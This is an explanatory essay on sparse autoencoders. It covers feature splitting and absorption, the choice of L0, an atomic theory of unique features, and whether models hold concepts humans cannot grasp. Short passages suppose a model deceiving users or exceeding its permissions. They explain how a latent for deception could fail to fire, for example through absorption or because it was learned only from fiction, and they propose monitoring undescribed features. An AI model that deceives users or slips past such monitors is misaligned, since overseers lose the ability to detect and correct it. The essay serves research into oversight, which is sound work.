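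Agreement between runs is necessary for a search to have found the one correct list, but it isn't sufficient. The ReLU version's runs agree, but that isn't enough reason to choose it. It explains the least variance, and runs can agree because they share the same error. A good reconstruction also doesn't guarantee agreement, and *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) makes the same point about SAEs that behave alike.

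### Larger dictionaries split and combine features

The list also changes with the size of the dictionary. In feature splitting, several narrower latents in a larger SAE replace one broad latent in a smaller one. In early work on SAEs, Anthropic found a latent for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger SAE had three latents instead, one each for letters, digits and encoded text within base64.

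Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, asked whether SAEs of any size find a canonical list, which they define as unique, complete and made of units that don't divide further. They trained eight SAEs on GPT-2, with 768 to 98,304 latents, and added latents from larger SAEs to smaller ones. If adding a latent reduced the reconstruction error, the latent carried information that the smaller SAE lacked. If the error grew, the smaller SAE already represented the latent's information, which was then counted twice.

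Some latents in the larger SAEs carried new information, which confirms that the smaller SAEs were incomplete. Others duplicated information the smaller SAEs already had. Some of these duplicates closely resembled several latents in the smaller SAE at once, as a "blue square" latent would resemble both "blue" and "square". Lewis Smith's coloured shapes example illustrated the same effect, and this result shows it in a real model.

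Leask and colleagues trained a second SAE on the directions of the first SAE's latents. It broke a latent for Einstein into parts that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". This is good evidence that latents have internal structure, but weaker evidence that Einstein isn't a feature of the model, because a model could have a separate Einstein feature and still place its direction near those of related concepts. Determining whether the model has such a feature would require an experiment on what later layers do with the direction.

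### Specific latents absorb general ones

Absorption is harder to notice than splitting, because the general latent still seems to be there. Suppose a model has a feature for words that start with L and another for the word "lion". The SAE has a latent for each, but the "starts with L" latent is not active on "lion", because the "lion" latent also encodes that the word starts with L.

The sparsity penalty rewards this, just as it rewarded combined entries for the coloured shapes. If the "lion" latent points along the sum of the two directions, it can reconstruct the activation by itself, with a smaller penalty than two separate latents would incur. Combining the coloured shapes took nine entries instead of six, but absorption needs no extra entries because "lion" always starts with L.

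*A is for Absorption* (2024) measured both effects in Gemma Scope using words' first letters, where the right answer is known. To detect splitting, the researchers predicted a word's first letter from a single latent and then from two. The second latent made little difference for N but improved the prediction considerably for L, which suggests that the SAE had divided the L feature between the two latents. Absorption was more common in larger SAEs and in those with fewer active latents.

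An absorbed latent is a particular problem for monitoring. Someone might find a latent for deception, test it on many examples and confirm that it works. The latent could be on the list with a nearly correct description and still fail to activate on one kind of deception, because a narrower latent had absorbed it in those cases.

*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) shows that this follows from the training objective. In the version with a sparsity penalty, no optimal latent is active only when another latent is active. A "lion" latent would break this rule if the SAE also had a latent that was active for every word starting with L. So when an SAE doesn't show a hierarchy, we can't conclude that the model lacks one.

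Dorrell also considers a dictionary that grows without limit. An ideal one keeps refining its categories until each direction that occurs in the data has its own entry. In that limit, training can no longer get stuck in a suboptimal solution, which removes one cause of disagreement between runs. But the dictionary then lists the examples rather than the features underlying them.

### The wrong number of active latents

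Researchers must also choose how many latents are active on an average input, a number called L0. They have usually treated this as a tradeoff, in which fewer active latents make the code easier to read but the reconstruction worse. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) argues that L0 has a correct value and that other values give wrong features.

One experiment used artificial data containing five features, each present on 40% of inputs, so that two were active on average. The first feature tended to occur with each of the other four. An SAE with L0 set to 2 recovered all five. Another SAE started at the correct solution but had L0 set to 1.8. Training moved it away from that solution, and the latents for the other four features each picked up some of the first. When the first feature instead tended not to occur with the others, their latents picked up a negative amount of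 it. In a language model, this could mean that a latent for French poetry also includes a small negative amount of a Harry Potter feature.

An SAE with the wrong features can have a lower reconstruction error than one with the correct features. One experiment with 50 features and a true L0 of 11 compared a trained SAE with one built from the true features, with L0 set to 5 for both. The trained SAE had an error of 2.73, while the one with the true features had an error of 4.88. Choosing between them by reconstruction error would therefore mean discarding the correct list. Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but many latents were still correct.

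They suggest choosing the L0 at which latents overlap least with one another. This method found the right value in the artificial data. In Gemma 2 2B, its choice matched the L0 that gave the best predictions of labels from a few latents. They conclude that most commonly used SAEs have too low an L0.

If that is correct, some of the evidence against a single list comes from badly configured tools. But the comparisons between runs seem to conflict with this explanation. In GPT-2, raising the number of active latents from 32 to 80 increased the unstable share from 5% to 12%, and Paulo and Belrose also found less agreement with more active latents. The findings are compatible if SAEs with few active latents reliably learn the same mixtures. Still, nobody can identify a setting at which runs converge on better features.

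### Random networks and chance findings

A network with random weights has learned no concepts, so an SAE trained on it shows what the method produces when there are no learned concepts to find. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) reports that automated scores of how interpretable an SAE's latents are do not separate random networks from trained ones. The structure of the input text passes through even a random network, so a latent that responds to a particular word can get an accurate description without the model having learned anything.

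*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) freezes some parts of the SAE at random values instead of randomising the model. These SAEs scored nearly as well as fully trained ones, including on a test of how well labels can be predicted from only five latents. Good scores on such tests are therefore weak evidence that an SAE has found the model's own features.

Agreement between SAE training runs distinguishes a trained model from a random one better than description scores do. When Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a randomly initialised GPT-2, descriptions of the latents could still score well, but the share of stable latents, meaning those that recur across runs, fell sharply. This is probably the best reason to think that the stable latents reflect something the model learned.

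Another approach is to control statistically for chance findings. A researcher who compares thousands of latents with some label will find many that seem related to it by luck. Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, adapts a method called knockoffs. For each latent, it creates a fake copy with the same correlations with the other latents but no information about the label beyond what the real latents contain. A classifier then predicts the label from real and fake latents together, and each real latent gets the score

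$$W_j = |\beta_j| - |\tilde\beta_j|$$

where $\beta_j$ is the classifier's weight on the latent and $\tilde\beta_j$ its weight on the copy. Chance should favour the copy as often as the original. The number of strongly negative scores therefore gives an estimate of how many strongly positive ones are due to luck, and the method sets its threshold accordingly.

Enkhbayar took the 512 most active latents in an SAE for Pythia 70M and tested them on film reviews labelled as positive or negative. With a target of at most 10% false discoveries on average, the method selected 129 latents. The guarantee is approximate here because the copies are made by assuming that latents are normally distributed, but latents are often exactly zero.

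The paper goes too far in calling the other 75% noise or spurious correlations. A latent for question marks might be a good feature of the model and still carry no information about whether a review is positive. The method helps limit false claims about a particular task, but it can't show which latents belong on the model's list of features or which features the list is missing.

### The atomic theory

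Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) make the strongest case for a single list in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*. They turn the linear representation hypothesis into a precise postulate and prove that, under further conditions, only one efficient dictionary fits. They call its entries atomic features, or atoms.

The postulate is that for every input $x$, the model's representation is

$$f(x) = A\,z(x)$$

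Each of the $M$ columns of $A$ is the direction of one atom. The entries of $z(x)$ are the atoms' strengths, which are never negative, and at most $K$ of them are above zero on any input. The directions must also be distinct enough that, for some fixed $\gamma > 0$,

$$\lVert A v \rVert \ge \gamma\, \lVert v \rVert \quad \text{for every } v \text{ with at most } 2K \text{ nonzero entries}$$

This condition ensures that two different sets of strengths never produce the same representation. If $z$ and $z'$ did, $A(z - z')$ would be zero. Since $z - z'$ has at most $2K$ nonzero entries, the condition implies that $z - z'$ is also zero, so $z$ and $z'$ are equal.

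That makes the strengths unique once someone has the right directions. The uniqueness theorem concerns the directions themselves. It says that any other dictionary that describes every input exactly must be the same as the atomic one, apart from the order of its entries, if it meets any of these conditions:

- It has the same number of entries and the same maximum number active.
- It has a smaller maximum number active, however many entries it has.
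- It has fewer entries and a maximum number active below $2K$.

So a shorter list is possible only if some inputs need at least twice as many active entries.

### What the uniqueness theorem assumes

The theorem does not rule out the dictionary of combinations that described every coloured shape with one active entry instead of two, because it applies only when the features are "rich". This means that every set of $K$ atoms must occur together, and their strengths must vary so much that no finite number of lower-dimensional slices contains them all. In the example, red and circle always had the same strength, so one entry could cover both. If a red circle could also be strongly red and weakly circular, one entry would no longer be enough.

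Richness is a demanding assumption. With $M = 131{,}072$ and $K = 128$, the sizes of the largest dictionaries in the paper, it requires about $10^{439}$ sets of atoms to occur. Many of these combinations make no sense, such as a text written entirely in Arabic and entirely in Korean. A model that reads texts of limited length also has only finitely many possible inputs. Finitely many points fit on finitely many lines, so such a model can never strictly meet the condition when $K$ is at least 2. An approximate version of the theorem might hold for real models, but it would need its own proof.

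### The recovery principle

Real SAEs are too small to hold every atom and see only a sample of text. The recovery principle covers this case. Number the atoms from most to least common, and let $p_i$ be the chance that atom $i$ is present. A dictionary with $m$ entries recovers atom $i$ if

$$p_i \ge C\,T(m), \quad \text{where } T(m) = \sum_{j > m} p_j$$

In words, an atom has to be common enough compared with all the atoms ranked below $m$ put together. $C$ is a constant that doesn't depend on the size of the dictionary. The dictionary must have a reconstruction error within a fixed factor of the best possible and use the right $K$. The text must also be such that whenever one atom is present, any other has at least some minimum chance of being absent. This rules out pairs like the song and its singer.

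The guarantee is much weaker than the idea behind it. If an atom's frequency is proportional to $1/\text{rank}^2$, the guarantee covers some unknown constant times $\sqrt{m}$ atoms, and $\sqrt{m}$ is 64 for a dictionary of 4,096. Under Zipf's law, it may cover none. If a dictionary had room for 1% of the atoms, the rest would together be about 4.6 times as frequent as the most common atom, so the guarantee would cover even that atom only if $C$ were below about 0.22. Peng and colleagues call their guarantees fairly weak and report that in simulations, SAEs recovered a much larger share of the atoms than the guarantees cover.

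A further theorem covers hierarchies, in which a specific atom such as "jazz" occurs only when a general one such as "music" does. A large enough dictionary should have a latent that is active for each. But the directions are no longer unique, since for any number $\lambda$

$$z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 = (z_1 + \lambda z_2)\,a_1 + z_2\,(a_2 - \lambda a_1)$$

If atom 2 is never present without atom 1, both sides have the same latents active on the same inputs for any $\lambda \ge 0$. The two sides are therefore interchangeable for detecting jazz but not for steering, because adding $a_2$ and adding $a_2 - \lambda a_1$ would have different effects.

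### Testing the theory on two embedding models

Peng and colleagues tested the theory on two embedding models, Gemini Embedding 2 and Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B. An embedding model turns a whole text into one list of numbers so that software can compare texts. They trained SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on 90 million texts.

The theory predicts that larger dictionaries keep the common features of smaller ones. In SAEs with 4,096 latents, 72.6% of directions for Gemini and 69.4% for Nemotron had a match in all five larger sizes. Comparing the texts that activated the latents, instead of their directions, gave 59.7% for Gemini and 66.4% for Nemotron.

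It also predicts that SAEs trained on different text share the features common in both. The researchers trained SAEs on five selections of text, including one built from Wikipedia and one without it. Depending on the pair of SAEs, between 26% and 59% of directions matched. With principal component analysis, most pairs had no matches, and the highest share was 15%. This is a rather weak baseline, because principal components with similar variance can rotate freely when the data change slightly.

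The most surprising prediction is that general features lost to splitting should come back in still larger dictionaries. This table follows the latent for words starting with "a" and gives the share of cases on which it was active, for four pairs of opening letters:

| Latents in the SAE | "ah" | "ab" | "ap" | "as" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 100% | 96% | 88% | 99% |
| 2,048 | 100% | 24% | 34% | 39% |
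| 131,072 | 100% | 95% | 93% | 98% |

Peng and colleagues explain this with "molecules", which are latents that combine several atoms. The smallest SAE has room for one latent that covers the whole family. A medium one has room for a latent for each pair of letters, and each of these combines "starts with a" with the more specific feature. Only the largest has room for separate latents for the general feature and the specific ones. The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues allowed the smaller SAEs as many active latents as the largest ones, which supports the claim that too low an L0 causes splitting.

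Larger SAEs had about as many broad latents as smaller SAEs, plus additional narrow ones, which challenges the view that features just keep dividing. By contrast, a method that clusters texts produced only smaller clusters as the number of clusters grew.

### What the remaining mismatch means

About 30% of the directions in the 4,096-latent dictionaries were missing from at least one larger dictionary. On the atomic theory, many of these would be molecules that split into separate latents in larger dictionaries. For example, one latent combined the word "transform", the Transformers films and electrical transformers, and the largest SAE had separate latents for them. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory hard to refute, because any latent that persists counts as an atom and any that disappears counts as a molecule. The theory therefore needs to predict which latents will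 persist. It does predict that common latents persist more often, and they did.

The 70% that matched may not all be atoms either, because the threshold was again 0.7, which an equal mixture of two features can pass. The matches are also only about 2,900 latents (70% of 4,096), or 2% of the largest dictionary. The result supports a fixed core of common features but provides little evidence about the other 98%, where researchers would have to look for rare ones.

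The atomic theory and the results from different random seeds conflict less than they seem to, because both are consistent with a core of features that most SAEs learn and a long tail that varies between SAEs. Peng and colleagues expect the tail to become stable as dictionaries grow, while Paulo and Belrose found that agreement between seeds fell with size. The first trend follows the same common features into larger dictionaries, while the second covers every latent in a dictionary, including the newest and rarest. The obvious next test is to train several of the largest SAEs from different seeds with a well-chosen L0 and check whether the latents that were unstable at smaller sizes become stable.

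### Whether the results carry over to generative models

Developers train embedding models to place similar texts close together. By contrast, a generative model's residual stream includes intermediate results, the position in the sentence and signals that control attention, many of which may not be sparse. Some dense latents, for example, are active on more than half of all tokens. Peng and colleagues describe residual streams as a natural next step.

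The GPT-2 results give some reason for optimism because half of the latents were stable, and Gerasimov and colleagues also found a substantial stable group in Gemma 2 and Pythia models. But nobody has yet shown that general features return in large SAEs trained on a generative model, so it is premature to assume that larger SAEs will undo feature splitting in these models.

The theory also assumes that the representation is exactly a sparse sum of atoms. The recovery principle allows for SAE errors but has no term for any part of the activation that isn't made of atoms. Earlier work found a nonlinear part of the reconstruction error that didn't shrink as dictionaries grew. This is compatible with the theory if that part consists of rare atoms. Otherwise, the assumption is false as stated, and it is unclear how much of the uniqueness result would remain.

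Curved features also make it hard to say which list is correct. If a model represented colour as a continuous circle, a dictionary could cover it with ten evenly spaced entries, or with the same ten rotated by any angle, and there would be no reason to prefer one set. Peng and colleagues reply that ordinary features can also produce curves when they are active together in the right pattern, and that small groups of latents reproduced the curves for dates and colours. This shows only that ordinary features could be producing the curves. The evidence that Llama 3.1 8B has seven separate weekday states fits their account better than a continuous circle would.

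### Which assumptions make a list unique

Squires and Ravikumar separate the contributions of two sets of assumptions, one about how concepts occur and the other about how they turn into activations. Each set allows some ways of rewriting the concepts without changing the data. The list of concepts is unique if every rewriting that both sets allow merely reorders or rescales it.

Suppose the activation is a linear mixture of concept strengths, $a = Gc$, and the strengths are independent and follow normal distributions with the same spread. For any rotation $R$,

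$$a = Gc = (G R^{-1})(R c)$$

The rotated strengths $Rc$ are also independent and normal, so nothing in the data favors the original concepts over the rotated ones. If the strengths are independent but not normal, then by a classical result any rotation that mixes them makes them dependent, and the concepts become identifiable. Linearity holds in both cases, so the difference comes from how the concept strengths are distributed.

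Sparsity can play the same role, because rotating a sparse code usually makes it dense. But the classical theorems typically also assume that features occur independently and that their directions overlap little, as Costa and Tolooshams (2026) note in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*. Language routinely violates the independence assumption; for example, "Paris" makes "France" more likely.

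Dorrell asks which features an ideal dictionary would keep once it had them, without assuming how the data arose. Features are safe if, while any one of them is off, the others still vary over their full range. Categories that exclude each other are often safe too, but a feature that occurs only alongside another is not. On this account, an SAE could be reliable for some of a model's concepts and unreliable for others, and researchers can partly check which by looking at how latents occur together.

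The SAE's design also introduces assumptions. Costa and Tolooshams show that a simple SAE, which uses the same weights to read and write each latent and adds no constants, tends to push the directions of latents that are active together towards right angles. If the model represents "dog" and "greyhound" with similar directions, such an SAE would push its directions for them further apart.

The assumption that features occur separately is the one most likely to fail in safety work. Suppose an SAE's training text contains deception only inside fiction. The SAE could then reduce its sparsity penalty by learning one latent that combines the two, which a reader would reasonably describe as "lying characters in stories". If the model later deceived a user in an ordinary conversation, that latent might be weakly active or inactive. A larger dictionary trained on the same text might not fix this.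 Adding text in which people deceive each other outside fiction would make the SAE more likely to learn a separate latent for deception.

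## Concepts that may have no human counterpart

A search could find every feature in a model, including some that people can't understand. For example, independent searches might all find the same direction, and experiments might show that the model relies on it, yet nobody could say what it represents.

People often call such concepts "alien", but they use the word for at least four situations:

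| Situation | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody has looked for the concept | Whether the first and fifteenth words of a text both contain the letter "a" | A search that doesn't start from familiar concepts |
| People lack the concept but could learn it | A chess idea that no human player has used | Teaching |
| The concept has no short description | A category that only a list of thousands of unrelated cases would pin down | A long description, or a name for it |
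| People could not grasp the concept with any amount of help | No confirmed example | Nothing |

### Explanatory optimism

Ayonrinde and Jaburi use "alien" only for concepts that people could not grasp. They write $C_M$ for the set of concepts a machine understands and $C_H$ for the set its human interpreter understands. The machine's concepts that the person lacks are then $C_M \setminus C_H$. Effort, translation or a good explanation may bring some of these within reach. The alien concepts, $C_A$, are those that matter to the model's computation and stay out of reach even then:

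$$C_A \subset C_M \setminus C_H$$

They argue that interpretability depends on such concepts being rare or unimportant. They call this conjecture the principle of explanatory optimism, and it comes in two strengths:

- The strong principle is that people can understand everything important to the behaviour of an intelligence of the relevant kind.
- The weak principle is that people can understand most of it.

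"The relevant kind" leaves a serious gap, because both versions of the principle cover only an intelligence "within some explanatory complexity class", and Ayonrinde and Jaburi leave the definition of that class to future work. If the class contained only systems that people can understand, the principle would be trivially true. They acknowledge that they give no arguments for the principle, and they invite others to prove or refute it.

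Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other, so by analogy, perhaps a mind that can explain things in general can understand any other mind of the same class, given enough time, good explanations and memory aids. But simulating a system is much easier than understanding it. Someone with pencil and paper, doing one multiplication per second, could compute the first token from a language model with 7 billion weights in about 220 years and still not understand why the prediction was right.

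The weak principle is easier to believe, but it wouldn't support the claim that a model lacks a particular concept, such as deceiving users. That concept might be in the part people didn't understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi suggest that variance explained could measure "most", but a high score can hide large gaps.

### Counting the possible distinctions

Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026), in *Xeno-Interpretability*, make the fullest case for taking unfamiliar concepts seriously. They call a distinction a xeno-representation if a model represents and uses it but people have no adequate concept for it. This definition is broader than Ayonrinde and Jaburi's because it leaves open whether people could acquire the concept later. One of their hypothetical examples is an arbitrary spelling pattern. Because they say people could describe this pattern completely, it belongs in the top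 row of the table.

Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A model's internal states allow far more distinctions than people could ever describe.
2. Nothing about a network's design requires every useful distinction to match a human concept.
3. Researchers mostly look for concepts that people already have.
4. The familiar concepts they have found are therefore weak evidence that all of a model's concepts are familiar.

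The claim about numbers depends on counting any set of internal states as a possible distinction. For example, "the model is processing a plural noun" picks out one set of states. A layer with $N$ possible states has $2^N$ such sets. Even ten neurons, each on or off, have 1,024 states and so $2^{1024}$ sets. There are fewer than $2^{1000}$ strings of ones and zeros shorter than 1,000 digits, so fewer than one set in 16 million could have a description that short. Describing most of the sets would take something close to a full list of their members.

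If activations could take any value on a continuous scale, some sets of states would have no finite description. One can put all finite descriptions in a numbered list, but by a theorem of Cantor's, no such list can contain every set that can be formed from infinitely many states.

This proves very little about trained models. Ten light switches also have $2^{1024}$ sets of states, but that doesn't show that they contain alien concepts. Pierucci and colleagues acknowledge that most of these sets are arbitrary divisions of the activation space. They count a distinction as a representation only if the model tracks it reliably and uses it, and they say it is an empirical question whether any such representation lies beyond human concepts.

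The infinite version of the argument seems irrelevant even to what is possible in a real network, because a real network is a finite program. Any distinction it computes has a finite description, such as "run these weights up to layer 20 and check whether this number exceeds 3". The experiments that Pierucci and colleagues propose also need a finite procedure for detecting each representation, so they could never find one that had no finite description. The real worry is that the only accurate description of some concept might be billions of numbers long.

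The claim about network design has better support. Mathematicians have proved that large enough networks can approximate a very wide range of functions. The theorems require these functions to have properties such as continuity, but don't require that people can understand them. As Pierucci and colleagues say, the theorems describe what a network could represent, and training determines which of those possibilities it uses.

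### Whether researchers find only what they look for

The argument about search bias is stronger because it doesn't depend on counting. Like probes, some other methods need someone to name the concept first. Network Dissection compares the units of an image model with a fixed vocabulary of objects, textures and colours, and researchers who build "persona vectors" start from a written description of a character trait.

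Suppose researchers train a probe for each of 1,000 human concepts, and every probe works. They would get the same result whether the model had no other concepts or a million others, so the probes provide no evidence about what share of the model's concepts have human counterparts.

Sparse autoencoders are a partial exception, since they learn their latents without labels. If many latents turn out to have sensible descriptions, that is some evidence that familiar concepts are common. Pierucci and colleagues reply that researchers still judge the results by whether people can label them. This reply is somewhat persuasive, because even latents from a network with random weights can get high description scores, and a familiar label may fit an unfamiliar concept well enough to pass a test.

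Hewitt, Geirhos and Kim (2025), in *We Can't Understand AI Using our Existing Vocabulary*, call this confirmation bias. Their example is the "sentiment neuron", a unit OpenAI researchers found in 2017 whose activity matched the sentiment of film reviews reasonably well. Calling it "sentiment" suggests that the network has the human concept. They would rather call it sentiment$_M$, M for "machine", as a reminder that it probably differs from human sentiment in ways nobody has worked out.

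Some of the latents that nobody has managed to describe may represent unfamiliar concepts, but they could equally be mixtures of ordinary features. Search bias is a good reason not to assume that all of a model's concepts are familiar, but it can't be used to estimate how many are unfamiliar.

### How researchers could recognise an unfamiliar concept

Pierucci and colleagues propose that a candidate should meet three conditions:

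- Researchers can find the same internal structure reliably across a defined set of contexts.
- Changing the structure changes the model's later computation or its behaviour.
- Attempts to describe its meaning give weak or inconsistent results, although the structure itself stays stable.

They recommend comparing each intervention with a push of the same size in a random direction, and testing each candidate on data that wasn't used to find it.

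These precautions help establish that a structure matters, but not that its meaning is unfamiliar. A polysemantic neuron, such as the one that responds to cats' faces and the fronts of cars, might meet all three conditions even though both are familiar. A useful fourth condition would be that nobody can split the candidate into simpler features that people understand. This would be hard to check because it depends on finding the right units, which is already difficult for familiar features.

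The requirement that descriptions fail is also an absence claim, since it means concluding that no good description exists because nobody has found one. How reliable that conclusion is depends on who looked and how hard. A musician might recognise a pattern that a team of programmers could not name.

One of their hypothetical cases shows what a convincing example might look like. In it, a feature is active for a deceptive promise, a musical cadence that doesn't resolve as expected, an exception that changes how a legal rule applies, and a late branch that changes the result of a computer program. "Violated expectations" describes all of these, but the model may be grouping them by something more specific. Researchers could use the phrase to predict which new inputs would activate the feature. If the predictions failed in a consistent way, that would be evidence of a different concept, and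 the pattern of failures might help identify it.

Pierucci and colleagues also imagine gradually moving a model's activations from "love" towards "Gödel's second incompleteness theorem". A halfway point always exists geometrically, but they acknowledge that it is interesting only if the model treats it as meaningful. Gupta and colleagues' results for points halfway between weekdays suggest that a model may not. Pierucci and colleagues report no experiments of their own, and nobody has yet used their test to identify a xeno-representation.

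### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

The best evidence about unfamiliar concepts comes from chess. AlphaZero learned only by playing against itself, without studying human games, and it plays better than any person. In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts in AlphaZero's network that human players lack and tried to teach them to grandmasters.

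They assumed that each concept is a direction in activation space that helps explain why AlphaZero prefers one plan to another. AlphaZero's search produces a preferred sequence of moves and many rejected ones. Let $z_t^+$ be the network's activation after $t$ moves of the preferred sequence, and $z_t^-$ the activation at the same point in a rejected one. They looked for the vector $v$ with the smallest total of absolute entries such that

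$$v \cdot z_t^+ \ge v \cdot z_t^- \quad \text{for every step } t$$

This method finds a concept that is more strongly present throughout the preferred plan. For plans that avoid something, the researchers reversed the inequality. To favour advanced ideas, they used only positions where a version of AlphaZero and a noticeably stronger one disagreed about the best move.

The method produced many vectors, and the researchers kept only those that passed two filters. One filter tested whether a concept could be taught to another AI system. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that agreed with the final version on fewer than 20% of the positions illustrating the concept. The researchers trained it on some of those positions and tested it on others. Students trained this way improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. This filter removed 97.6%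 of the concepts.

The other filter was for novelty. Schut and colleagues recorded the network's activations on 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games and the same number from human games. They kept a concept only if directions from AlphaZero's games reconstructed it better than directions from human games did. This removed 27.1% of what remained, leaving fewer than 2% of the original vectors. The test is objective but rather indirect, because an idea can be missing from grandmasters' games if they considered it and thought it was bad.

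Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, then each solved puzzles based on three or four concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new puzzles based on the same concepts. Nobody told them what the concepts were or which puzzles shared a concept. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after | Change in percentage points |
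|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +42 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 | +25 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 | +17 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 | +9 |
| Total | 13 of 52 | 24 of 51 | +22 |

Scores rose for eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for three and fell for two. In one puzzle, AlphaZero moved a bishop to provoke a small pawn advance, then retreated the bishop to the square the grandmaster had originally chosen. The pawn advance weakened the opponent's king just enough to make a later queen sacrifice work. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards.

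The average gain was 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues report a standard error of 0.12, which looks too small. Scores change by whole puzzles, and eight rose, three stayed the same and two fell, for a net gain of 11 puzzles. With those results, the usual formula gives a standard error of at least 0.32. The average gain would still be up to 2.7 standard errors above zero, so it probably isn't noise. But the study had no control group of grandmasters who studied unrelated puzzles, as it did for the AI students. Schut and colleagues acknowledge that the lesson may have prompted players to look for strange moves in general, and that the study is only a proof of concept.

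If the grandmasters learned the concepts, they did so without a verbal description. Schut and colleagues found it hard to say what the puzzles for one concept had in common, and their description of it is vague. People can apparently learn to use a concept from examples even when nobody can state it, so the lack of a description doesn't show that a concept is beyond human understanding.

The study provides much less evidence about whether any concepts are beyond human understanding. The preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (Schut, Tomašev and colleagues, 2023) described AlphaZero's extra knowledge as "ultimately not beyond human grasp". The experiment can't establish that, because the researchers had already discarded every concept that they could not teach to another AI system. Many of the discarded vectors were probably useless or applied to a single position, but any concepts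 that humans can't understand could have been among them. The students were also among the best chess players in the world. A concept that only they can learn would still be out of reach for most of the people who might need to check a model.

### New words for a model's concepts

Language models have concepts about many subjects that have no experts comparable to chess grandmasters. Hewitt and colleagues suggest inventing words for these concepts. They add a word to a model's vocabulary and train only the list of numbers that represents it. Each training example pairs a prompt containing the word with a preferred response and a rejected one. The word comes to mean whatever makes the preferred responses more likely. Because the rest of the model is unchanged, it behaves exactly as before when a prompt doesn't contain the word.

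Two of their experiments taught human concepts to Gemma, an open-weight model from Google. One new word made Gemma much better at writing responses of a requested length. Another made its answers more varied. Without it, Gemma nearly always said 5 or 7 when asked to guess a number from 1 to 9, so 100 guesses had only about a 20% chance of including a number chosen at random. The second word raised that chance substantially.

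A third experiment instead tried to name one of Gemma's own concepts. Hewitt and colleagues had Gemma write several responses to each prompt and score them, then trained a word, good$_M$, on the difference between its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring responses. Gemma gave an average score of 3.8 out of 5 to responses requested as "extremely good$_M$" and 3.2 to those requested as "extremely not good$_M$". A request for an extremely good$_M$ tiramisu recipe produced an effusive recipe, while the opposite request produced a refusal on safety grounds.

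This shows that a new word can refer to something about a model's preferences and still work when combined with ordinary words such as "not". It doesn't show that the concept is unfamiliar to people. Hewitt and colleagues don't report how Gemma scored responses to a request for an ordinary "good" answer, so the new word may mean little more than "good". They also found that Gemma often gave refusals its lowest scores, so the word may mean something like "effusive and not a refusal", which is easy to understand.

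A name also doesn't explain anything by itself. A researcher could use good$_M$ in prompts for years and know only which responses it tends to produce. Hewitt and colleagues recognise this, and they want new words for concepts just beyond what people already understand but that people could learn. They also accept that ordinary language could probably describe any concept, though the description would be long and cumbersome. They argue for new words mainly because short names are convenient and easy to combine, as "house" is in "houseboat". So although they call AlphaZero's concepts "alien, but learnable", their method isn't aimed at concepts that are alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense.

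### Patterns that people cannot see

Work on image classifiers gives the clearest evidence that networks can use distinctions people don't. In 2019, Ilyas and colleagues described patterns in images that predict the correct label but mean nothing to people. Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite that work among their examples of networks that rely on concepts humans don't find obvious. Hewitt and colleagues expect a related problem, adversarial examples (inputs altered to make a model fail), to persist as models grow and to remain hard for people to reason about.

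It isn't clear that such patterns are alien concepts. A computer can display the exact value of every pixel, so people have a full description of any particular pattern. But they can't see the pattern, and they lack a short account of why it goes with one label rather than another. People can't see ultraviolet light either, but they have a concept of it because they built instruments to detect it. Something similar may apply to networks that process signals from electronic noses or touch sensors, which Pierucci and colleagues offer as examples of systems that divide up the world differently from human senses.

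### How much overlap to expect

Hewitt and colleagues deny that networks learn human concepts by default. They assume that people and machines conceptualise the world differently, and they expect that even concepts the two seem to share would differ on close inspection. They also expect the gap to grow as models surpass people, since people by definition don't yet know how to do what a superhuman system does.

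Superhuman performance does not by itself show that a model uses concepts people lack. Schut and colleagues list computing power as one of several possible sources of superhuman ability. A calculator, for example, outperforms people at long division without using any concept that a schoolchild lacks. A model could likewise outperform people by applying familiar concepts faster, more consistently or to more cases.

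The usual reply to the sceptics is that language models learn mostly from human writing. Writers choose their words according to human concepts, so a model that tracks those concepts will predict the next word better. Pierucci and colleagues accept that this should produce a large overlap between human concepts and the model's. Overlap can also arise without human data, because people and machines sometimes face the same problem. The rules of chess, for example, make some distinctions useful to any strong player. *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero* (2022) reports that probes could recover many human chess concepts from AlphaZero's network, although it had never seen a human game.

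A model trained to predict human text is likely to share many concepts with people, but not necessarily all of them. The model must also keep track of intermediate information, and nothing about the text requires it to divide up that work in ways people would recognise. Agreement between different models wouldn't show that the overlap with human concepts is complete, since the models could all share a concept that people lack.

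The reply also applies less well to training that doesn't use human text. Pierucci and colleagues cite Lee, Cho and Kiela, who studied agents that first learned to communicate in human language and then trained only to succeed at a task. The agents' messages drifted away from ordinary language but remained useful to the agents. Kottur and colleagues trained agents together and found that they reached nearly perfect scores with codes that people found hard to interpret. A strange code can still express ordinary concepts, so these results don't show that the agents had unfamiliar ones. But they are a reason to expect less overlap with human concepts in systems that developers train heavily on task success or train to cooperate.

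### Monitoring a feature that nobody can describe

Researchers don't always need to understand a feature to use it. If a direction reliably became active shortly before a model exceeded its permissions, developers could treat it as a warning without knowing what it stood for. Pierucci and colleagues argue for this approach and suggest that control may sometimes have to come before understanding. A complete list with some descriptions left blank would therefore be more useful than one that omitted those features, because researchers could at least monitor them and test what they do.

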